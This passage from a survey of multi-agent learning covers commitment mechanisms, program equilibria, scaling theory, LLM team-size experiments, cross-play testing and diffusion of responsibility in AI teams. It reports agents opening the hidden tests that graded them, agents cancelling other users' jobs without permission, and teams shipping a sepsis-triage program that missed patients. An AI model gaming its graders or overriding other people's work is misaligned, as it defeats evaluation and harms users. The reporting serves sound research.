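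Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of commitment. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay agents that promise to stay, and those that accept can't leave early. In the second, the same party asks agents to commit without pay, and they can leave with one round's notice. In the third, the agents (depositors, lenders or backers) form their own coalition. Members can see how much the group has committed, and they too can leave after giving notice. The table shows the share of 35 simulations in which the bank survived, the borrower paid its debts or the project launched.

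| | Bank run | Loans | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Unpaid commitments did better than paid ones in the first two settings. Promised payments count as debts, so a bank that pays for commitments also weakens its finances, and the banks in the simulation made few such offers. On average, depositors committed 11.9 units of money when they formed coalitions and 8.9 when the bank paid for commitments.

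Fu and colleagues' conclusion that payment is never the best option holds for their welfare measure but not for the number of crowdfunding projects launched, which was highest with paid commitments. The whole difference came from Claude Sonnet and Qwen. Claude launched all five of its projects when the founder paid for pledges and none under the other two arrangements, while Qwen launched four with payment and five without.

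Simulations also succeeded more often when agents committed money early. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of simulations succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Early commitments probably reassured the other agents, but the comparison doesn't prove this, since models that commit readily may also be less likely to withdraw.

The mechanisms did little for agents that didn't use them effectively. With coalitions available, two GPT models survived only one of ten bank runs between them, while DeepSeek survived all five of its runs with no commitments. Each simulation used copies of one model in every role, so the results don't show how a mixed group would behave.

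The software blocked any withdrawal that would have broken a commitment. It also certified what agents disclosed, so they could keep information private but couldn't lie about it. A real financial system would need institutions to enforce commitments and verify disclosures. If a depositor could secretly withdraw committed money, or a bank could exaggerate how much others had committed, the announced total would no longer be a good reason to stay.

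### Commitments through readable source code

If agents can read each other's programs, the programs can serve as commitments. Each owner submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither owner could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest example, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, each earns 2. An owner who submits anything else against it faces defection and earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once, without payments or a mediator. However, a difference as trivial as a renamed variable makes the program defect.

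Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that look at behaviour instead. One of them, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so nobody can exploit it.

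Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. The reasoning looks circular, since each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "a proof of this claim would make the claim true" can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both copies cooperate. A short enough proof of it would make them do so, so the theorem applies and each copy finds the proof. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

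Agents that can read each other's code could do without a third party to collect payments under a contract or act for them under mediation. But each agent has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the owner can't swap it afterwards. The programs must also finish running, and they might never finish if each simulates the other, since each simulation then contains another one. A self-learning agent's code would have to include its learning rule, because the behaviour checked today may change after the next update.

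Real agents usually know much less about each other, perhaps only that they use models from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a probability for every program its partner might be running. The agents can cooperate as before if these probabilities identify the partner's program exactly, but they are back in the original dilemma if the probabilities reveal nothing. In experiments between these extremes, more transparency led to more cooperation.

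Analysing code is also hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's source code. Program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Language models might make this easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has agents publish their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model reads and applies. If two agents each publish a strategy of cooperating with similar strategies, the model can recognise the similarity even if the wording differs. But the model interprets strategies by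 judgement rather than proof, so DupocBot's protection against exploitation doesn't carry over, and an agent might write its strategy in a way that misleads the model.

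## Going from a few agents to many

Most of the games so far had two agents. Methods that work for two often fail for ten, because every extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions. If each agent has 10 actions, three agents have 1,000 joint actions and ten agents have 10 billion. Ten agents trying one joint action per second would need about 317 years to try them all, and they would have to do so in every state.

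An independent learner avoids this problem by keeping values only for its own 10 actions, but it then can't determine whether a poor reward came from its own action or another agent's. Several methods fall between these extremes, and each involves a trade-off.

### Learning without a table of every joint action

A coordination graph links only the agents whose actions affect one another directly. Buşoniu and colleagues give an example in which the joint value for four agents splits into three parts:

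Q(x, u) = Q₁(x, u₁, u₂) + Q₂(x, u₁, u₃) + Q₃(x, u₃, u₄)

With 10 actions per agent, each part needs a table of 100 entries per state, so the group stores 300 values instead of 10,000. It can also find the best joint action without checking all 10,000. Agent 4 appears only in Q₃, so it works out its best reply to each of agent 3's actions. Agent 2 does the same for agent 1's actions. Agents 1 and 3 then compare their 100 possible pairs of actions, including what agents 2 and 4 would add with their best replies. They choose the best pair, and agents 2 and 4 play the replies they have prepared. The procedure looks up 300 values. For ten agents in a line, it would look up 900 instead of 10 billion.

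The method works only if the value splits up this way. The value of a stag hunt that needs all five hunters doesn't, because no sum of pairwise terms can represent a reward that appears only when all five take part. The simplest split has one term per agent and no links, and it fails even in the obstacle game. Left-left and right-right are worth 20 in total, while left-right and right-left are worth −10 in total. If each robot contributed a separate term, the two totals would be equal, because each includes every robot's term for left and for right exactly once.

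Too many links cause a different problem. If every pair of the ten agents is linked, the 45 tables hold only 4,500 entries, but each agent's best reply depends on the other nine agents' actions, which can combine in a billion ways.

Mean-field methods replace the other agents' individual actions with a summary, usually the share of them choosing each action. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to Q-learning in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learns how good its action is against the average behaviour of its neighbours, so the size of the problem no longer depends on how many neighbours it has. If the others choose independently, the summary also becomes more reliable as the group grows. When 100 agents each toss a fair coin to choose between two servers, the share at server A is between 40% and 60% in about 96% of rounds. With ten agents, the share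 is in that range in only about 66% of rounds.

The summary leaves out who did what, so it suits congestion better than tasks with distinct roles. It can also mislead when agents tend to make the same choice. Suppose an agent shares two servers, A and B, with eight others, and each server can process five jobs. If four of the others always go to each server, the agent's job always succeeds. If all eight go to A half the time and to B the other half, each server still gets four of their jobs on average, but the agent's job succeeds only 78% of the time. Copies of one language model tend to choose alike in this way, so a designer should check how correlated their choices are before relying on averages.

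V-learning lets each agent learn without tracking joint actions or knowing what the others did. Each agent keeps a value for each state, which estimates how much reward it will collect from there, and runs a separate no-regret learner in each state to choose among its own actions. After acting, it adds the reward it received to its value for the next state. It moves the old state's value towards this sum and also uses the sum to update that state's no-regret learner.

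Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved in *V-Learning* that the amount of data this requires depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, not on the number of possible combinations of all the agents' actions. For ten agents with 10 actions each, the relevant number is 10 instead of 10 billion. The proof covers tasks that run in episodes of fixed length.

In general, the agents reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore its signals, although it might gain by ignoring a particular signal after seeing it. To play the equilibrium after training, the agents also need a shared source of random numbers to choose which moments of training to copy. As with other no-regret learning, the outcome may be poor. The table of states can also still become enormous, since ten robots that can each be in 100 places have 10²⁰ possible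 arrangements.

### Why more agents can make learning unstable

Even if each agent has little to store, a large group may never settle. An agent's rewards shift whenever any agent it interacts with changes its behaviour, and these shifts can add up as the number of such agents grows. Exploration pulls each agent back towards random choice, but this pull doesn't get stronger in larger groups. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that chaos becomes more common as agents are added, according to Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*. In chaotic learning, strategies keep changing without ever repeating, and tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths.

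That earlier work assumed that every agent interacts with every other. Hussain and Belardinelli instead placed Q-learners on a network, where each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. They drew the payoffs at random and varied how strongly the two sides' interests conflicted. When one side's gain was the other's loss, learning was stable with little exploration. As the games moved away from pure competition, agents needed more exploration to settle. The number of neighbours each agent had affected stability, but the total number of agents did not. Their calculation is exact only for games with very many actions in which all agents have equally many neighbours, but their simulations of smaller games agreed with it.

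Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved a guarantee for any set of payoffs on such a network. Their exploration rate is the temperature τ used earlier. The learning dynamics converge to a single quantal response equilibrium if every agent satisfies

τ > δ × number of neighbours

where δ is the most that one neighbour can change the reward for any of the agent's actions by switching its own.

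In a game that pays an agent 1 for each neighbour that chooses the same action, one neighbour can change a reward by at most 1, so δ = 1. On a ring, every agent has two neighbours, and any exploration rate above 2 is enough, however many agents the ring has. If 50 agents are all connected to one another, each has 49 neighbours, and the rate must be above 49.

A star network, in which 49 agents each connect only to a central one, is an intermediate case. The condition above requires a rate over 49 for the central agent but only over 1 for the others. Hussain and colleagues also prove a version based on the whole network's structure, which applies when every pair plays the same game. Under that version, a rate above 7 for every agent is enough.

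In simulations of games that tend to cycle, agents connected in a ring needed the same amount of exploration no matter how many of them there were. In a fully connected network, the amount needed rose in proportion to the number of agents.

### When stability prevents a convention

These exploration rates are very high. If the matching game has two actions and all of an agent's neighbours choose A, the agent chooses A only 73% of the time, both with two neighbours and a rate of 2 and with 49 neighbours and a rate of 49.

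The guarantee also rules out conventions, because it allows only one equilibrium and the matching game treats all actions alike. If that equilibrium favoured A, swapping the names of A and B would give a second equilibrium that favoured B. Every agent must therefore choose uniformly at random. Learning is stable, but with two actions, agents on the ring earn 1 on average instead of the 2 they would get from a convention, and agents in the fully connected group earn 24.5 instead of 49.

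The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a designer doesn't have to accept this. With two actions, the equations show that random choice stops being the only equilibrium once the rate falls below 1 on the ring or 24.5 in the fully connected group. At a rate of 10, the fully connected agents can settle on a convention that each follows 99% of the time. The condition is also stricter than necessary for the two cleaning robots, requiring a rate above 3 when any rate above 1.25 stops them from breaking their tie.

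Sparse networks have the drawback that they can leave agents divided between two conventions. On a ring with a rate of 0.1, one stretch of agents can settle on A and the next on B, while an agent between them chooses at random because it has one neighbour of each kind. A fully connected group can't stay divided like this, because agents in the minority earn more by joining the majority. Extra links make learning harder to stabilise, but they also help a convention spread to everyone.

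Hussain and colleagues propose a way to reduce exploration without losing stability:

1. Start with exploration rates that satisfy the condition, and let the agents settle.
2. For each agent, calculate how much it could gain by switching to its best action.
3. Lower the exploration rate of the agent with the most to gain, and let the group learn again.
4. Repeat until the agents no longer settle, then return to the last strategies that were stable.

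The group counts as settled when the probability of every action has varied by less than 0.001% over the last 500 rounds. In one five-agent game, the agents moved steadily closer to a Nash equilibrium until learning became unstable after about 80,000 rounds. The scheme generally brought agents closer to equilibrium in 500 random games with 15 agents on a ring. It would be hard to use across competing companies because it needs a central authority that can see each agent's strategy and adjust how much that agent explores.

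The scheme also doesn't measure welfare, which a designer would have to track separately. When everyone in the matching game chooses at random, no agent can gain by switching alone, so the group is already at an exact Nash equilibrium. The measure in step 2 is then zero for every agent, even though they could all earn twice as much.

### How team size affects language-model agents

Language-model agents don't have an exploration rate with guarantees of this kind, so evidence about larger teams has to come from experiments. One limit comes from the task. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if a share p of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the team can finish faster than one worker by at most a factor of

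1 / (1 − p + p/n)

Five agents can finish a task at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be divided, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if only 20% can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared this limit with the results of teams running three models on coding, data analysis and graphics tasks. Tasks that were easier to divide generally gained more from extra agents, though the results varied by model.

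Dividing the work can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving the agent and each team the same computing budget. The table shows averages across all the tasks.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents whose outputs are joined | 37.0% | 11.4 |
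| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Agents directed by an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised performance from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately before combining their findings. In a planning task based on Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, while the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To craft an item, the single agent looked up the recipe and placed the materials. A team used up its budget on messages because it assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

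Kim and colleagues suggest that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule of thumb is useful, but the evidence for it is mixed. It held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in two later tests. However, the statistical term for it was no longer reliable when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same task set. Their full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

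The best number of agents varies too. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents out of a maximum of nine, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that larger teams generally did better on research tasks, but three Qwen agents outperformed five. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them, and total use kept rising beyond that.

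Much larger groups don't necessarily do worse. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents running GPT-4.1-mini organised themselves in groups of 64 to 256. The quality score was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the group of 256, about 45% of agents chose to stay idle. Staying idle is a sensible way to avoid interfering with others' work, but the similar scores imply that the extra 192 agents added almost nothing.

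Another reason for diminishing returns is that similar agents make similar mistakes. If every pair of agents' errors has a correlation of ρ, a standard formula from statistics gives the number of fully independent agents that n of them are worth when their answers are averaged:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that figure above five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more flexible formula. Designers can fit it to a small pilot to estimate whether a team is approaching such a hard ceiling or would still gain independent evidence from more agents.

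### How larger teams coordinate

The amount of communication might also limit team size, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and file operation in 1,902 runs by teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. In one programming task, each agent held part of a shared specification, and in another, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation.

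At first, the number of messages grew almost with the square of team size, largely because each agent introduced itself to all the others. In a 16-step calculation, teams of four agents sent an average of 21 messages, while teams of eight and teams of sixteen both averaged 47. The largest teams mostly stopped writing to individuals and addressed everyone at once.

The number of partners an agent kept depended on the task. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as partners if at least one had sent the other two or more messages. With eight agents, the average agent had 5.5 partners when they shared a specification and 3.0 when they worked on a chain of steps. In the 16-agent chain, the average was 0.28. A chain of tasks limits an agent's contacts, much like the ring in the theory. However, messages measure who talks to whom, not whose actions affect whose rewards.

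Shared files can reduce the work of communicating, because an agent writes a file once and any number of others can read it. Requiring eight-agent teams to coordinate through files lowered output by about 42% on the shared specification, but raised it by 10% on the chain, where agents already passed their work through files.

The clearest failure occurred when a rule was split between two agents, and it had little to do with how much the agents talked. Teams of two and four completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine out of ten runs, but teams of eight failed every time. The specification required the agent calculating tax to pass on unrounded figures and the agent formatting the invoice to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and saw both instructions. In teams of eight, the steps went to different agents, and each saw only its own instruction.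 The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs but didn't settle it.

Size alone can't explain this, since teams of 16 succeeded in all 20 runs of the longer calculation under the same file policy. A designer would do better to make one agent responsible for each place where two agents' work meets. Simply naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably improve results. Some agents in the main runs opened the hidden tests that graded their work, but the findings about coordinators and shared files held in 244 further runs where agents could not access the real tests.

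Anthropic tested larger software teams on a less clearly defined job. Between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five models and three prompts. In one prompt, it told agents only to form teams. In another, it specified the kinds of team, and in the third, it appointed a chief executive to hand out work. The prompts made little difference, which agrees with the finding about coordinators.

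Anthropic measured the share of proposed code changes that the team merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, or how much an agent worked on files that others had largely written. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another would score about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, with a steep fall in larger teams | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
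| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the other models that merged most of their changes |

In teams of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by barely working together, which is reasonable when the work divides cleanly. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real collaboration. These results measure how well the agents avoided blocking one another, but not the quality of what they built. Every team produced a poor game that ran at the wrong speed for human players and had a baffling interface.

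Large groups do better when one agent's mistake doesn't undermine another's work. Anthropic also asked 45 agents running Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a forum for coordination and peer review. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections. Within them, the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so using both approaches would have found more than using either alone.

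### What has become of the survey's open issues

In 2008, Buşoniu and colleagues ended their survey with problems that kept the algorithms of the time from practical use, chiefly scalability. Neural networks have since replaced tables of values in most applications, and V-learning has removed the dependence on joint actions for one important class of tasks. They also warned that learning without prior knowledge would be very slow, and suggested human teachers, informative rewards and built-in reflexes. Language models now start with a great deal of knowledge from text. There is still no guarantee that large neural networks will converge when several of them learn together.

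Progress on incomplete and uncertain observations has been mainly practical. Agents now use neural networks with memory to infer what they can't see, and designers often train a team with access to everyone's observations, then have each agent act using only its own. The Hanabi agents described earlier play well without seeing their own cards. But finding the best joint policy for agents that see different things is extremely hard in the worst case, even for two agents, so no method can find it quickly in every case.

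The survey also asked for learning goals suited to tasks with many states, because researchers had mostly defined goals for one-state games and applied them state by state. In newer theory, the goal is that no agent can gain by changing its policy for the whole task, and V-learning meets one version of this goal. But Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two agents if their policies may depend only on the current state. Simple learning rules find such equilibria easily in one-state games, so this result supports the survey's doubt that goals would carry over from one setting to the other.

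Buşoniu and colleagues wanted guarantees about performance during learning as well as at the end. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how far this is possible when an agent can't see what the others do. Doing nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight can require an impractical amount of data. But an agent can keep its average reward close to what it could have guaranteed itself, no matter how many opponents it faces. This extends the earlier safety requirement to tasks with many states. The guarantee limits only average losses over the whole learning period, so an agent may still do very badly in a particular episode.

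The least progress has been in analysing the environment and the agents' learning as one system. The survey expected tools from control theory to help, since the environment and the learning both change over time and affect each other. Researchers have proved convergence in some special cases. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021), for example, proves it for tasks in which a single shared function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy. But Hussain and colleagues' network guarantee still applies only to games with one state, and they name adding states as a next step. Teams of software agents are further from any such theory, because the code they write becomes the environment they all keep working in.

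## Testing agents together before release

When theory can't predict what a group of agents will do, a designer can run the group in a simulation and observe the result. Testing each agent alone isn't enough. The Gradient Institute (2025), a research organisation, warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. For example, each may skip a check that it regards as another agent's job.

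### A test procedure

1. Choose the population. List the agents likely to meet in use, with their models, instructions, tools and memories. The proportions matter too. In an example from Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, a maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a minority or a majority on the road, so it has to test both.
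2. Add partners that the agents have never trained with.
3. Run the same task with one agent that has all the information and serves every user. If this agent also fails, the task may simply be too hard.
4. Vary the number of agents. Keep resources in proportion, because otherwise larger groups also face greater scarcity.
5. Measure welfare, fairness and time to resolution, and repeat each condition many times.

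One measure of fairness is Jain's index. If xᵢ is the share of user i's goal that the group achieves, the index for n users is

(Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²)

Jain's fairness index equals 1 if all users do equally well and 1/n if only one of n users gets anything. If four users achieve 80%, 80%, 40% and 40% of their goals, the index is 0.9. It would also be 1 if everyone achieved only 10%, so it is useful only alongside a measure of welfare. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the rewards of the unfamiliar partners as well, since the tested agents might do well at their expense.

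Time to resolution is how long the agents take to end a conflict. Some conflicts never end, so an average over those that do would leave out the worst runs. A designer can instead report the share of conflicts settled within one hour, two hours and so on.

A short test can easily miss a rare failure. If 30 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

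### Self-play and cross-play

Cross-play, which pairs separately developed agents, can reverse a ranking based on self-play. A game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows why a designer needs both tests.

An observer sees either a cat or a dog, and a guesser tries to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The observer can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the guesser sees the animal too. The guesser can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

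Suppose agent A uses "light on" to mean a cat and agent B uses it to mean a dog. Agent C is cautious. It removes the wall when it is the observer and declines to guess when it sees only a light. The pairs score as follows.

| | A guesses | B guesses | C guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A observes | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| B observes | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C observes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 8.3, and the six cross-play scores off the diagonal average −1.5. Wolski and colleagues use the difference between the two averages, here 9.8, to judge whether separately trained agents are compatible. C has the lowest self-play score but the highest cross-play average, at 2.75 compared with −3.6 for both A and B.

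Language models made the same mistake as A and B. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took this to mean a dog. Each model had reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. Across the models Hayler and colleagues paired, scores were well below the 5 that removing the wall guarantees. More capable models did not reliably do better, and two fairly small ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually played like C.

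GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. In that case, it mostly switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal was useless. Giving all the agents a short text of general coordination principles led them to remove the wall consistently.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* by having newer models write programs to play for them. The models could test and revise each program, but only in self-play. The table shows scores in one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention during play. Cross-play here pairs separate runs of the same method.

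| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 145 | −81 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Newer models probably don't fully explain this result. GPT-5.6 Sol coordinates well here, but in the cat-and-dog game it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The chance to test and revise a program may have helped, although the games also differ.

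The choice of partners determines what a cross-play test can reveal. Chirra and colleagues point out that partners can be varied and unfamiliar and still not resemble anyone the agent will meet in use. For the card game Hanabi, they therefore used as partners several programs that learned from records of human games and one that follows conventions human players have agreed on.

Testing agents with a partner that behaves badly is also useful. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with one another in a prisoner's dilemma, but defected when paired with an eight-billion-parameter model that usually defected. Defecting is a sensible response to a defector, but self-play would not have shown how easily cooperation could collapse in a mixed population.

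### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Melting Pot, a standard test released in 2021, focuses on how reinforcement learning agents perform with unfamiliar partners. Developers can train their agents in the test environment, such as a game about harvesting a shared orchard, but not with the "background population" of other agents that will join them in the test. Leibo and colleagues built more than 80 such scenarios, with two to sixteen players.

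In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the test shows whether a few newcomers can upset their cooperation. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the others' habits. A universalisation test fills every place with copies of one policy to see what happens when every agent follows it.

Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained for their own reward. This agrees with the later finding that language models trained for joint reward are easy to exploit. Testing the agents only with familiar partners would have made training for the group's reward look like the better method.

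The second version, described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), grew to 50 environments and more than 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023). Researchers still use it. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested a new method in Melting Pot's cooperative mining game, with three partners excluded from training.

The Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 25 teams. Every team used the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and could change only the software around it, such as the agent's memory. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages,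 and played social dilemmas in a reality show.

The agents averaged 0.426, on a scale from the worst possible score to the best, in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so these participants may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

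The contest is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, because the model it used was small even then. Its successors use stronger models. Some, like CoopEval, still score agents on abstract games, while others give them tools and practical tasks.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each user's agent needs the same limited resource. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a separate agent for each user, either with or without a way to send messages. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings, used up to five models, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

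In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that can't cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their corrections merged before a software release. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displace. The table shows results for two Claude models, with separate agents allowed to message each other. The first two rows give the percentage of the best achievable value, and the third gives the percentage of urgent cases handled successfully.

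| | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. One user makes a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

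The causes differed by setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in larger groups never acted. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted, but in groups of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. No agent decided which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every group size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the shared agent.

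The budget test also shows why measuring welfare alone is not enough. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so a designer looking only at total value would prefer agents that override other people's work. Opus 5 also spread its results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, as measured by Jain's index.

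The clinic agents often knew that a patient was urgent but offered a later date or some other alternative. Communication wasn't the main obstacle. In matching runs, Opus 5 agents without direct messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that could send them, though both groups could read shared patient notes. After Paliskara and colleagues told each separate agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The shared agents weren't given these instructions, so these figures don't show that separate agents are better.

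The personal assistants often placed orders before reading their messages. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message was in its context only 47–67% of the time when it ordered. Letting only a lead agent place the order made no difference. The researchers then reran failed cases with a software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This recovered 73.1% of the failed cases with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Rerunning them without the rule recovered 45.5% and 30.3%, so the rule accounted for only part of the recovery.

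### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents with a shared goal can also behave worse as a team than alone. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* found that, across 12 consulting and software tasks, teams served business goals better than a single agent but acted less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

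In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

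(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to give up some safety or some savings. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one programmer agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

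The order was reversed on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's good result on one task is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on another.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Averaged across models, the single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the team. After statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points.

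This is good evidence for the explanation, but not proof. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements for the whole program, set by the manager, with one programmer who was responsible for meeting them and had authority to change any file. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Larger software teams had gained little from a general coordinator, so the authority to correct a specific kind of failure may matter more than the title of coordinator.

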